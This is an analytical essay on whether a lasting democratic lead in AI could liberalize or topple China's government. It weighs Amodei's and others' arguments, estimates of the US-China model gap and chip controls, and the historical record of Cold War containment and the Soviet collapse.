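# Would a lasting democratic lead in AI change authoritarian governments?

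## What is the hope, and who holds it?

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government wants its own side to be ahead. An AI lead is how far, in months or years, one side's most capable systems are ahead of the other's. People who want democracies to hold such a lead usually cite defence, trade or safety. Some of them also hope and expect that if democracies stay ahead for long enough, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and other authoritarian governments will loosen their control or lose power.

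The hope has a precedent in containment, the policy the United States followed towards the Soviet Union after 1947. The United States blocked Soviet expansion and waited for the Soviet system to soften or break up, as the American diplomat George Kennan had predicted it would. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Discussions of this hope often conflate liberalization with regime change. A government liberalizes when it loosens its political controls, whether or not it becomes a democracy. Regime change replaces a country's rulers and its rules of government, not only its leader. If the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power but let newspapers attack the Politburo, China would have liberalized without regime change. A general who overthrew the Party and ruled by decree would have changed the regime without liberalizing the country.

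### Why a lead might decide national power

The hope is most closely associated with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. His case starts from a forecast of "powerful AI", which his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be a year or two away, though he says it could be much further off.

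In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a government with 100 million of these geniuses assigning 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind might face the leader as medieval swordsmen would face Marines from the Second World War. He also expects the gap to widen, since each generation of AI can help to design the next.

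This is why much of the argument is about compute, the advanced chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. American and allied firms make the best chips and the machines that produce them, so the US government can try technology denial, which means withholding goods, tools or knowledge from a rival, mainly through export controls.

Today's gap is far shorter than three years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and calls such estimates uncertain. In *The Race to What*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how a marginal advantage in a model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should stop counting. The comparison with swordsmen assumes answers to these questions.

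### The argument of 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) contains the fullest statement of the hope, in its section on peace and governance. Most of the essay is about medicine and economic growth.

He begins by recalling that Francis Fukuyama predicted a final triumph of liberal democracy, and that American policymakers believed free trade would liberalize China as it grew richer. Neither happened. He also sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will structurally favour democracy and peace the way he thinks it will favour health. If anything, he worries that it will do the reverse, because it could improve the surveillance and propaganda that autocrats want. Any democratic result would have to come from what people do with the technology.

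Amodei proposes that democracies follow an "entente strategy", a name he credits to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies first gains a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) while offering a growing group of countries a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than fighting a stronger opponent. Democracies might then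 be able to make their advantage last, which would result in what he calls an "eternal 1991".

The bargain Amodei describes for the hardest adversaries is about competition between states, and a one-party state could accept it and remain a one-party state. He says the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country would still be open. But if democracies control the most powerful AI, he writes, AI may favour democracy everywhere after all, because democracies could counter autocrats' propaganda and supply information and AI services that autocracies have no technical means to block.

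Amodei gives two reasons why AI would tilt politics toward democracy. First, better health, education and mental well-being all go with lower support for authoritarian leaders, so a world that AI has made better off should be more democratic, other things being equal. Second, AI could help citizens overcome preference falsification, the habit of hiding one's real political opinions because stating them is risky. Repressive governments benefit from this habit because when everyone hides their opinions, nobody can tell how many others are discontented. Amodei's example is Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and wrote about how to overcome this problem. Amodei imagines a superhumanly good AI version of Popović in everybody's pocket, which dictators couldn't block or censor.

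The caveat and the hope are therefore barely consistent, since AI might favour democracy in a world that democracies dominate, even though it does not do so alone. The hope depends almost entirely on the lead, and Amodei does not settle on how long the lead has to last. He asks for an advantage that could be "even just a temporary one", and a paragraph later he hopes for something durable, even eternal. These are different policies, because a lead that its holder means to keep, with no stated end date or condition for ending it, is indefinite superiority, and a rival will react to that prospect differently than to a head start of a few years.

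Few people have taken up the democratizing half of the essay as directly as Anders Corr, the political scientist who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*. His *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025) lays out how this would happen. The democracies would first offer Beijing AI-enhanced civilian goods and services on condition that it stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens would learn more about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr thinks the benefits might be so large that the coalition could trade them for democratic reforms, or that autocracies would lift censorship voluntarily to get them. He says the plan requires the democracies to have a monopoly over the most powerful AI, and AI to become vastly more knowledgeable than all of present science.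 He also changes Amodei's "durable" advantage to a permanent one.

Corr has published his sequence, so Beijing would know, when deciding whether to accept the goods, that the people offering them expect the same technology to end its censorship and eventually its rule. Corr does not address this difficulty.

### How Amodei's position moved in 2026

The January essay is much more pessimistic. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit and leave populations unable to overthrow their governments. If he is right, waiting could favour the autocrats, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind containment.

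He wants democracies to refuse to sell the CCP chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and he now also wants them to be able to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He does not say what that would involve, or whether the aim is to weaken such governments, change how they behave or bring them down. He writes that a coalition with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also mentions a stronger view, that once powerful AI exists people will be unable to accept autocracy as a form of government, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution.

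In the same essay he describes a different use for the lead. Denying chips to autocracies for a few years would create a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. This requires no political change in China.

By June the incentive had become membership in a coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another and keep authority over their own affairs, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met these standards. This is conditionality, a benefit offered only in return for stated reforms. The 2024 bargain required the worst adversaries only to stop competing, whereas a government that wanted to join under the June terms would have to give up a tool that it may be using to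 stay in power. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, and he wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that refuse.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also wanted to hold China back. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays a Chinese state newspaper's report, says he expected his measures to widen the American lead significantly over the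 next three to five years, which he called the period when AI matters most geopolitically. The older hope is still in the essay's first paragraph, which lists a "renaissance of democracy and freedom" among the things AI could bring.

Amodei (2026) took the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November. He rejected a halt to AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, and he wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while holding firm on export controls. He also welcomed the White House's new hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. In his 2024 essay, he hoped to see the Chinese government isolated and perhaps eventually liberalized, but now he also wants its cooperation. He has not renounced his earlier hope, but his argument for a lead now depends on it much less.

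### Leading without the hope

Suppose the democracies stay ahead in AI for thirty years, nobody attacks them, and the CCP still governs China exactly as it does now. This would satisfy people who wanted the lead only for security, but disappoint those who hoped it would change authoritarian governments.

Anthropic's May paper argues for a lead on security grounds. The company wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It expects such a lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI, improve their cyber defences and deter aggression, and to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also argues that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States is well ahead. It never lists a change in China's government as an aim. The closest it comes is to expect that AI shaped by democratic values will make it harder for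 authoritarian states to infringe rights, which concerns how such states behave, whoever rules them.

The paper is less clear about when the competition would be over. Anthropic asks for a "near-term lead", but it also describes an ongoing contest with no finish line and names no condition under which the controls on China would end. A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that Anthropic wants indefinite superiority.

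Politicians express the hope more bluntly. Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" while opposing calls for a slowdown (cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His remark does not address how China should govern itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a lead at least as large as Amodei does, but he would use it to promise authoritarian governments that they will be left alone. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on the coming of superintelligence, he argues that once an American victory is plain, Washington should offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. The benefits on offer look much like Amodei's. But a democracy that kept this guarantee could not run the information campaign that Amodei described in 2024,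 let alone degrade autocracies from the inside.

### Interests and objections

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this. It sells access to its models, and NDTV reports that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot threaten its market share by offering models close to the American frontier, often at a fraction of the price. Chip controls would hold those competitors back, as would the measures Anthropic wants against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic also sells to governments. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Sputnik relays claims by critics in the Chinese state press that Anthropic's real motive is commercial.

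There is some evidence on the other side. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for Anthropic, said that the company had stopped serving firms majority-owned from China and other restricted regions, wherever those firms are based, and that no other frontier AI company had gone so far. The policy presumably costs Anthropic sales. Its argument could be right whatever its motive, but the motive is a good reason to test the claims about China on evidence that Anthropic did not supply.

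The best-known objection to the entente came within weeks of the 2024 essay. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He mainly argues that nobody knows how to control the systems such a race would produce, so winning may not leave the winner better off. He adds that some supporters privately call the idea "hegemony" or "crush China". His objection applies as much to simply wanting to lead as to hoping that a lead would change China's government, because it does not depend on what happens to that government.

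*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a different objection to Amodei, that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and does not by itself make that country a threat to others. People who want a lead for defence have to answer this objection, but those who hope a lead will change authoritarian governments can partly agree with it, since they hold that hope partly out of concern for the people living under them.

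Those people may see it differently. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu asks his readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI "forever", and he clearly expects a few companies to hoard it while everyone else makes do with weak AI. He wants the best systems to be open and cheap for everyone. He is only one researcher, and he says in the post that he is holding back because of the censors, so his post can't be taken as representative of Chinese opinion. Still, he sees a monopoly in the democratic lead, even though he is educated and worried about concentrated power and so is the sort of person an attractive lead ought to win over.

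### The argument in five premises

Stated as an argument, the hope needs five things to be true.

1. Democracies win an AI lead and keep it. The lead has to be large enough to matter and has to last long enough for politics to respond.
2. The lead puts pressure on the rival regime or attracts its people. Superior American models that leave the CCP no weaker, and that Chinese citizens barely notice, would change nothing.
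3. The regime cannot offset this. It might police its citizens more closely, appeal to nationalism, find substitutes for what it cannot buy, or get by with AI that is somewhat worse but good enough.
4. What follows is more liberal. A government under strain may reform, but it may also harden, and its fall may bring in a military ruler or a civil war.
5. The risks on the way are acceptable. They include war, AI that its makers rushed and cannot control, and abuse of power by the democracies themselves, a danger that Amodei stresses in his January essay.

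Someone who wants only security doesn't need premises 2 to 4, only that the lead lasts and that the risks of pursuing it are tolerable. The hope depends on every premise, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next. For example, a policy could badly hurt the Chinese economy and still leave the Party more firmly in charge.

Premise 1 also doesn't separate the size of a lead from how long it lasts, and the two are easy to confuse because both are measured in months or years. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is the size of a lead, while Amodei's window of three to five years is a duration. Containment lasted 44 years before the Soviet Union broke up, so either AI would have to make political change much faster, or democracies would have to stay ahead for far longer than Amodei's window.

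The second premise is vague without an explanation of how a lead in AI would affect another country's politics. Such a lead might do so through five channels.

Economic strain is the channel most familiar from accounts of the Soviet collapse. The rival grows more slowly without the best AI, or spends so much trying to keep up that it has less for everything else. The second channel is lost legitimacy. Many governments rely on performance legitimacy, meaning that the public accepts them because they deliver results such as growth, order or national strength, and they could lose it if they visibly fall behind in a technology as important as AI. Outside information is the channel Amodei described in most detail in 2024, with AI services that evade the censor and show discontented people how many others agree with them. The June 2026 coalition and the more ambitious part of Corr's plan rely on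 conditional access, where the regime liberalizes, at least somewhat, because it must do so to receive the benefits.

In the last channel, the leading state uses its advantage to bring the other government down, by open force or covertly. This is usually called foreign-imposed regime change, meaning that another state is the main cause. Amodei does not propose this, though his line about disrupting autocracies from the inside comes close. A government targeted by such disruption could not reliably distinguish it from an attempted overthrow.

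## Could an AI lead last long enough to matter?

Premise 1 requires a lead that is both large and lasting. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to a *Foreign Policy* article that Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* retells in Russian. The American lead has therefore lasted about three years, but it has been small. The best Chinese models usually match American ones that are less than a year old.

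### How large is the gap?

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag. They take the best Chinese model available now and ask how long ago an American model was equally good.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Epoch combined many tests into one index and counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the estimate rose to six months. These estimates compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai made the strongest open models in the data.

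The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found in July that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against a whole network. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

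Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not match it. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had models write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. By October the leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind on hacking.

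Broader tests give similar or longer lags. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and placed it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with one OpenAI had released six months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's average lag of about seven months for Chinese models, and adds two months because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Most of the general estimates fall between six and nine months.

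Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A percentage gap is hard to convert into months, because every good model scores nearly 100% on some tests, which leaves little room for a difference. On one mathematics test in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 80%.

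Developers' own figures can mislead in the same way. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models on one hacking test. Two months later, Epoch's broader index placed GLM-5.3 half a year behind. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

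### What the chips buy

The American lead depends heavily on compute. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed just under the limits, and a year later the administration restricted those as well. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory too, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

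The Trump administration has been less consistent. In 2025 it scrapped a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to much of the world. It blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again within months in return for a share of the revenue. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 on similar terms.

Even so, the gap in compute is very large. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. China has plenty of electricity, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps little while advanced chips are scarce. Chinese AI companies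 also have less money to spend. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of the six leading ones at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic make.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, ChinaTalk reports. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP expects this to give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.

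A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. By this crude rule, a two-year lead from compute alone would require about a 170-fold advantage. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. By the same rule, that would give a lead of about 11 months, just short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

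Anthropic hopes for more because it expects the advantage to compound. A lab with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models increasingly help build their successors. In the strongest version of this argument, the leader develops each generation of AI faster than the last, and the follower falls far behind.

Faster progress can widen the gap in capabilities between two labs without lengthening the lag in time. Suppose a Chinese lab follows the same path as an American one, seven months later. When its models become good enough to speed up research, it gets the same boost, still seven months later. If capabilities double every four months, a seven-month lead makes the American lab's models about 3.4 times as capable, but that would rise to 128 times if capabilities came to double every month. For the lag to grow, the leader has to improve faster than the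 follower will at the same stage, perhaps because it has many more chips on which to run its AI researchers.

### How Chinese companies keep up

If compute alone should put Chinese labs 13 months behind, and they are only about seven months behind, something else is narrowing the gap. IFP attributes about six and a half months to distillation, though there is little evidence for this figure.

Much of the other evidence for large-scale distillation comes from Anthropic, which sells the models that Chinese labs copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in September of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with its models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers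 to find ways around them. When a model writes code on a customer's computer, the code and each of the model's actions are still visible, and a Chinese lab can train on both. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A lab that waits a few months can buy training material for a fraction of what American labs paid when it was new, and it can skip methods they have already found useless. In the extreme case, a spy who stole a model's weights could erase the lead in that model overnight, although the spy's country would still need chips to run it and to train the next one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting, so stopping every form of copying would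 only just bring the lead into Anthropic's range.

Chinese companies also get American chips despite the controls. Anthropic points to federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They could do this because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote in May. Closing the gap would hurt Chinese labs, and ChinaTalk thinks they may soon lose this access.

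China could also catch up by making its own chips, though this would take longer. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge the American lead, and Huawei's projected share for 2027 supports this for now. But Anthropic's scenarios stop in 2028, and a lead that lasted as long as containment did would have to survive decades of Chinese investment in chipmaking.

Open weights make it harder to keep AI from autocracies in general. Once a company publishes a model, nobody can withdraw it, so any government with enough chips can run a model only a few months behind the frontier. Running one may also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with the older American models used for comparison, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private,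 which would keep those models from other autocracies but not from Beijing.

China might also get more out of weaker models by using them more widely. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could outweigh lower model quality. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though Minval Politika notes that it is unclear what these percentages measure. Qian's warning against treating Chinese ambitions as achievements applies here, because the plan doesn't show that China will meet its targets.

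### What a two-year lead would be worth

AI researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need to do them. If that length doubles every four months, a 4-month lead means the leader's AI can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's can. A 12-month lead means tasks 8 times as long, and a 24-month lead means tasks 64 times as long.

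A country whose AI can complete tasks 64 times longer is not 64 times as powerful, because much useful work consists of short tasks that both sides' models can do. Building ships or drones also takes factories, materials and workers, which is why Bauschard asked how an advantage in models becomes military domination. The factor of 64 also depends on how quickly task length doubles. If it doubled every eight months, the same two-year lead would be a factor of 8.

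A modest lead can matter a great deal when a capability is all or nothing. For example, an attacker either gains control of a machine or doesn't, and Kimi K3 failed on all 41 of the Chrome flaws. But such an advantage lasts only until the follower's next model or two.

Current tests can't confirm that a two-year lead would let American models do tasks 64 times as long as Chinese models can. AISI's simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the July comparison, the two best American models already completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it once. If a Chinese model could reliably do 20-hour tasks, an American model with a two-year lead should manage tasks of 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. Testing this would take many projects of that length and a reliable way to mark them.

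### From a short lead to a permanent one

The lead Anthropic hopes for is very short compared with containment's 44 years. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China gets the capabilities of that year's American models in 2029 or 2030. The United States might still be ahead then, but the CCP would have the AI that was supposed to transform the balance of power. The pressure would last as long as containment did only if each new American advance mattered as much as the last.

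It is also unclear how large a lead its supporters want. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer.

A short lead could become permanent if the leader used it to stop its rival from ever catching up, for instance by sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks neither side is likely to gain a lasting lead. He points out that many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years.

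Without such a blow, the lead would last only if several things held at once. China would have to stay short of chips for decades, despite having every reason to make its own. AI would have to keep improving, because a follower would catch up if the leader reached a ceiling. The leader also could not lose much of its lead by slowing down for safety, which Amodei wants it to do. ChinaTalk thinks a slowdown would shrink the lead less than people fear, since Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from, but it expects limits on American labs' compute or research to shrink it somewhat.

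The copying would also have to stop, and this may be the hardest condition to reconcile with the entente strategy. ChinaTalk doubts that current defences will be enough unless American companies restrict access to their models far more drastically. But the strategy depends on offering AI's benefits to a growing group of countries, and every new customer gives Chinese labs another way to reach the models.

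## Did containment bring down the Soviet Union?

Historians disagree about how much containment contributed to the Soviet collapse. People who hope that an AI lead would change China usually assume that containment caused it.

### What Kennan expected

Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, asked what would happen inside the Soviet Union if the West blocked its expansion for 10 to 15 years. He thought the United States could add to the strain on the Soviet system and so promote "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

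Kennan saw the Communist Party as the Soviet Union's weak point. Power had changed hands only once, from Lenin to Stalin, and Stalin had needed 12 years and millions of deaths to secure it. Next time, rivals at the top might appeal for support to ordinary Party members, who had learned to obey but not to compromise. The Party had allowed no other independent organisation to exist, so a split in the Party could turn the country overnight from one of the strongest into one of the weakest. Kennan also thought the country was vulnerable because its population was exhausted and its economy was lopsided, with plenty of heavy industry but no proper road network, though he did not predict that it would go bankrupt.

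He gave the United States a limited part in this, writing that American behaviour alone could not bring about an early fall of Soviet power. He expected much of its influence to come from example. Communists believed that capitalism was dying, so a United States that ran its own affairs well would discourage them. He also warned against threats and bluster. Soviet leaders justified their police state by pointing to enemies abroad, and he wanted American demands to let them comply without humiliation.

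The split took longer than Kennan expected. The Soviet Union survived Stalin's death, and in 1964 the Party removed Nikita Khrushchev without any breakdown. But something like the split Kennan described did happen in 1990 and 1991. Boris Yeltsin, whom Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped from the leadership, appealed directly to Russian voters and used his popularity to take power away from the Soviet government. Kennan had imagined rivals appealing to Party members, not voters, but he had the mechanism roughly right. It is harder to credit him with predicting the outcome, because he set no date and "breakup or mellowing" covers most of what can happen to a dictatorship.

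Kennan disliked what became of his containment policy. According to P. M. Carpenter's introduction to Kennan's *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"*, he had meant political containment, such as the Marshall Plan of aid to Western Europe. Readers took him to mean military containment, and he later accepted the blame, admitting that his writing "was at best ambiguous". In Deseret News' *Neither major party can claim credit for ending the Cold War* (1992), he called the claim that the Republicans had won the Cold War "intrinsically silly", because no great country has that kind of influence over another's internal affairs. A text on an Oxford University Press teaching site quotes his view that the harsh tone of American policy did the "greatest damage" by slowing liberalization in Moscow.

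This is hard to reconcile with what Kennan wrote in 1947, that the United States could very well influence developments inside Russia. A Hoover Institution essay also criticizes him for never defining victory, and points out that the Soviet Union no longer exists. That is reasonable evidence that the West came out ahead, but it doesn't show what caused the collapse.

### Three events to explain

The Soviet collapse was three events, which may have had different causes. Between 1986 and 1990 Gorbachev liberalized the country by loosening censorship, holding contested elections and giving up the Communist Party's legal monopoly on power. In 1989 the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries.

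Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1994) gives American pressure the most credit. It claims that from 1982 Ronald Reagan and his advisers followed a plan to attack Soviet economic weaknesses. As The Moscow Times' *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?* describes the plan, they tried to leave Moscow short of foreign currency by working to lower the world oil price in 1985 and by using diplomacy and sabotage against the pipelines that would carry Soviet energy to Western Europe. The CIA also sent communications equipment to Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement, and the American arms build-up raised the cost of competing.

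Schweizer's evidence includes presidential directives and many interviews. Publishers Weekly's review of *Victory* mentions KGB generals and Politburo members among his sources, but The Moscow Times says that he relied mainly on Reagan's national security staff, who had a strong motive to believe that their plan had worked. Such evidence is much better for showing what an administration intended than what it achieved. According to American Heritage's *Postscript To The Cold War* (2025), Schweizer accepts that the Soviet Union might well have collapsed without Reagan, and argues only that Reagan hastened the process.

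### A challenger in decline

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) describes a slower kind of pressure, in which Reagan matters much less. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. A CIA estimate, which was probably too high, put the Soviet economy at 57% of American output in 1970, its peak. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Britain had fallen behind Germany at a similar rate before the First World War, but the Soviet Union was in a worse position because it was trying to overtake a country that had always been far richer and had rich allies.

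The Soviet Union was also paying for an enormous military. The CIA put its defence spending at 15% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1980, while the economist Clifford Gaddy estimated 20%, based on the share of the workforce in the defence sector. Nobody can be much more precise, because Soviet officials set prices by decree and the size of the economy is in dispute. Brooks and Wohlforth say the burden was at least four times the American one. This looks high, since the United States was then spending 5 to 6% of its GDP on defence, but even two and a half times the American share would be a great deal for the poorer country.

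From the late 1970s, Western companies increasingly shared research costs through alliances and spread their production across many countries. By many estimates, over 90% of these alliances in the 1980s were within Western Europe, Japan and North America, and they were concentrated in fields with military uses, such as microelectronics and aerospace. The Soviet Union had to make nearly everything within its own bloc. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced almost 8.7 million.

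This is the part of the Soviet story that most resembles the hope for an AI lead. Western governments restricted technology exports through a joint committee called CoCom, but the Soviet Union had already cut itself off from the world economy in the 1920s. Even without export controls, its planned economy, closed to foreign investors, would have missed most of the change.

Brooks and Wohlforth support their case with records of what Soviet leaders said in private. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Senior officers later said much the same in interviews and memoirs. Conservatives such as Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, who had not adopted liberal ideas from the West, also wanted to cut the costs of empire.

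But these conservatives wanted to improve central planning and did not want to put the Party's power to a vote. Decline can therefore explain why the Soviet Union retreated abroad, which was Brooks and Wohlforth's question, but not why it liberalized at home. A Chinese government under similar strain might likewise give up some foreign ambitions and keep its political system.

### Grain, oil and debt

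In *The Soviet Collapse*, Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after 1991, puts most of the blame on Soviet farming. He argues that Stalin's seizure of the peasants' property did lasting damage, and that state grain purchases stayed at about 65 million tons a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s while the urban population grew by 80 million. The country had to import grain, and since few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, it paid mostly with oil. New fields in Western Siberia and the high prices of the 1970s hid the problem for about a decade.

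On 13 September 1985 the Saudi oil minister announced that his country would stop protecting the oil price. Saudi production quadrupled within six months. Gaidar says the real price fell by about 75%, which cost the Soviet Union some $20 billion a year. Other estimates use different starting points. A column excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists gives a fall from about $25 a barrel to under $10, or more than 60%. Miller (2014), in *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems*, gives a fall from $35 at the start of the decade to $10, or 71%. He dates the low to 1985, which is too early if Gaidar is right about when the Saudis acted.

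Schweizer's argument depends a good deal on whether Washington influenced the Saudi decision. Gaidar writes that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made the Saudis want American protection, so Washington may have had some influence. But the Saudis also wanted to win back their share of the oil market, which gave them a reason to act without Reagan's encouragement.

The Soviet leaders could have cut food imports, cut the arms industry or made Eastern Europe pay for its oil in hard currency. Gaidar says they considered each option too dangerous and borrowed abroad instead. In 1989 they tried to assemble 300 banks for a large loan, but only five were willing. The only remaining lenders were Western governments, from which Gorbachev hoped to get $100 billion. These governments would not have lent to a leader who crushed demonstrations, so in Gaidar's view Gorbachev's need for money stopped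 him from using force to save Poland's communists in 1989. When Soviet troops used force in the Baltic republics in January 1991, Western governments made clear that the credit was at risk.

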